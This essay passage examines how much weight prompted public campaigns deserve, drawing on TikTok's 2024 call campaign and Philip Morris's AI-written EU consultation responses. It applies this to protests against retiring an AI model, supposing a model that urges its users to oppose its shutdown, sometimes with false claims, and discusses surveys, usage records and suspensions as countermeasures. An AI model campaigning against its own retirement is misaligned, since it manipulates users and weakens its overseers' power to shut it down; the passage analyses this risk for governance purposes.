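Even knowing who prompted a protest may not settle how much it should count. In March 2024, members of the US Congress introduced a bill to make the Chinese company ByteDance sell the video app TikTok or lose access to the American market. Axios' *Furious Congress plows forward with TikTok bill after user revolt* (2024) describes how TikTok responded by showing users a notice that warned of a "total ban", asked for their ZIP code and directed them to call their representative. The callers were real people, and TikTok's role in prompting them was public.

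Some offices received as many as 50 calls, according to Semafor's *TikTok campaign against ban backfires*, and an aide told Axios that one office had turned its phones off. TikTok had about 170 million American users, or roughly 390,000 for each of the 435 House districts, so 50 calls would come from about one user in 8,000. The calls mostly show that a few dozen can overwhelm a small office. They don't measure how many people cared, because others may have failed to get through and many users were too young to vote.

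Despite the calls, a House committee approved the bill 50–0 the same day, the full House passed it 352–65 six days later, and it became law the following month, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *TikTok on the Clock*. Axios took the unanimous vote as a sign of members' anger at the campaign. The bill might have passed easily anyway, since the White House had already indicated that President Biden would sign it.

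Supporters of the bill treated the calls as evidence against TikTok. In the House debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2024), Cathy McMorris Rodgers called them "a small taste" of how China's Communist Party could manipulate Americans. Ashley Hinson asked what would happen if TikTok told its users on election day that the election had been cancelled. The worry is reasonable because a company that can make thousands of people phone Congress overnight has real political power, whether or not this use of it was justified.

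But some staff overlooked the callers' own interests. Techdirt's *When Viral Advocacy Fails*, which opposed the bill, reports that they dismissed callers as pranksters or as people who spent all day on the app. It contrasts these callers with the internet users who called Congress in 2012 to oppose a copyright bill, after websites spent weeks planning a campaign with a clear message. A shopkeeper who sells through TikTok would lose the same income whether or not a pop-up had told her to call.

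Both sides also gave people wrong or incomplete information. TikTok warned of a total ban without saying that the app could stay if ByteDance sold it. Raja Krishnamoorthi, one of the bill's sponsors, told the House that TikTok had used geolocation data to target children and force them to call. By then, Axios had corrected its story to say that users typed in their ZIP codes and that TikTok hadn't used geolocation.

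Congressman Chris Smith wrote to TikTok on the day of the calls, asking for internal documents on who had conceived and approved the campaign. TikTok replied four days later and dismissed congressional interest in the matter as "offensive". A regulator facing a similar notice in a chat model should ask the same question, preferably with the legal power to get an answer. If the developer's staff wrote the notice, it is ordinary lobbying, but if the model produced it on its own without anyone's approval, the regulator has learned something important about the model.

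### Does prompted concern deserve less weight?

Europeans argued about this again in 2026, when the European Commission consulted the public on stricter tobacco rules. *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules*, by DutchNews, describes posters in tobacco shops with codes that led to an AI tool. The tool asked a few multiple-choice questions and wrote a first-person text that the user could send to the Commission. The consultation drew over 80,000 responses, and journalists ran about 65,000 of them through the AI detector Pangram. *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation* (Torbidoni, 2026) gives the share that appeared to be AI-written as 30% in one place and 35% in another.

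One reason to give such messages less weight is that the sponsor chose what people would say. Users of the tool could pick from eleven aspects of the rules that mattered to them, and only one favoured stricter regulation, according to the National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026). In at least 50 cases, the tool added arguments that the user hadn't selected. In a Dutch parliamentary motion, *Motie van het lid Synhaeve c.s* (2026), Synhaeve objected that the tools turned citizens into a conduit for the manufacturers' commercial position. Counting prompted messages in full would also reward the party with the most customers to prompt, and few parties have more than the developer of a popular chat model.

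On the other side, nearly all political opinion is prompted by someone, including newspapers, unions and friends. Votes still count when a Facebook banner reminded people to cast them. In *Greens and socialists try to block public consultations on tobacco legislation*, Vondra (2026), a Czech member of the European Parliament, argued that officials should engage with respondents' views and not challenge their right to take part. Philip Morris accused its critics of trying to discredit thousands of real citizens. The company is defending its own campaign, but its point about citizens doesn't depend on its motives.

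Prompted messages can be evidence both of individual need and of how many people care. If a prompted user explains that she can't read her mail without the model, her need is no smaller because she was prompted, and her reason should count in full once someone has confirmed it. The number of prompted messages deserves less weight as a measure of how many people care, because it depends so much on how many people the sponsor reached. A developer could fairly compare the number of messages on each side only if someone had prompted supporters of the retirement just as hard.

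People who acted on false information are a harder case. If a model falsely told its users that the developer would delete their saved chats, their anger is sincere but based on a mistake. The developer should correct the mistake and ask whether they still oppose the shutdown, rather than assume they would all change their minds.

A regulator can also act against a campaign without deciding which of the responses it prompted were sincere. For example, DutchNews' *Philip Morris rebuked over AI campaign against EU tobacco rules* reports that the Dutch advertising watchdog reprimanded Philip Morris for breaking the national ban on tobacco advertising.

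### Deciding without knowing the source

The simplest way to depend less on attribution is to weigh reasons instead of counting messages. Marcum and Paine, who both had to read public comments in their government jobs, point out that US administrative law doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. They warn that large totals can hide the few comments that would improve a rule. Weighing reasons also makes miscounts matter less. A developer could list every distinct reason for keeping the model, check the facts behind each one and publish a reply.

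Weighing reasons instead of counting responses isn't neutral. Tobacco Asia's *EU TPD reform faces opposition* reports that in the 2026 tobacco consultation, Smoke Free Partnership, an anti-smoking coalition, said consultations should inform policy and not determine it "on the basis of the volume of responses received". The principle is sound, but a group facing tens of thousands of hostile responses has an obvious reason to favour it. Weighing reasons also favours people who write well, and an AI can keep producing plausible reasons that staff must then check. Sometimes the number of people matters too. A developer might keep a model running for 50,000 blind users but arrange individual help for fifty.

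A random-sample survey can estimate that number. The developer, or preferably an independent pollster, chooses whom to ask, so a campaign can't add respondents by creating accounts after the announcement. Suppose the model has 10 million users and 4% of a random sample of 1,000 say its retirement would seriously harm them. With a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points, that implies between 280,000 and 520,000 users. The petition's 80,000 names would then understate how many users expect serious harm, even if half the names were fake.

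Surveys are bad at finding small groups with a lot to lose. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, so a random sample of 1,000 users would include about one of them. The pollster should draw an extra sample of heavy users and people who rely on accessibility tools, then weight the results so that these groups aren't overrepresented. AI agents can also fill in online surveys, so the pollster should reach some people by phone or post.

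The more basic objection is that a survey can measure opinion an AI has already shifted. If the model has spent a month telling its users that the retirement is unjust, even a perfect survey will measure their changed opinion. Asking people who never used the model would avoid most of its influence, but they also have the least to lose. If the developer has answers collected before the announcement, a better option is to survey the same people again and compare. The developer could also repeat the survey a few months later. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the AI's effect on attitudes had faded by then, while a blind user who lost a reading tool would presumably still miss it. Someone would still have to decide whether the original opinion deserves more weight than the later one. People can have good reasons for changing their minds, and some of those may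 have come from the model.

Usage records can help check what people say. If 80,000 people sign a petition for a model that only 30,000 people used last month, most of the signers can't be current users, though they may still have a legitimate concern, such as a relative who depends on the model. The developer can also look at what users do with the model and how many have already moved to its replacement. But how often people use a model doesn't prove how much they need it, since somebody might open it only during panic attacks. Usage can also be manipulated. A campaign's operator can inflate it with bots, and the developer can lower it by hiding the model in a menu, then report that few people use the model.

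A developer can also fix the criteria for a shutdown before anybody knows which model they will affect. It might promise to retire a model only when a replacement passes certain accessibility tests, and to delay by three months if it fails. Protesters could then delay the shutdown by showing that the replacement fails the tests, whether or not an AI prompted them to check. If it passes, more signatures wouldn't help. This removes much of the reward for faking a crowd, but it gives anyone who wants to protect future models a reason to influence the criteria while they are being written. No list of criteria will cover everything, either. One written in 2023 might have accounted for broken software but not for users' grief. The developer therefore needs a way to make exceptions, but every exception gives the next campaign a reason to push for another.

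Finally, the developer or regulator can take a reversible step while it investigates. For an ordinary retirement, this could be one fixed-length extension, announced in advance so that a bigger protest can't prolong it. For a dangerous model, it should mean taking the model offline first and keeping the weights, so that it can be restored if the concern proves wrong. Taking it offline also stops it from urging its users to protest. If new signatures then stop immediately, the model's urging may have contributed, although ordinary protests fade too.

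Both kinds of pause have drawbacks. An extension keeps the model online longer, which rewards whoever organised the protest, even if that was an AI. A suspended model can be restored, but some of the harm to its users may be permanent. A small company may go bankrupt during a two-month suspension, and someone who talked to the model every night may struggle to get through those months. Whoever orders a suspension should therefore set an end date and specify what evidence would bring the model back, and the developer should help the people who can't wait.
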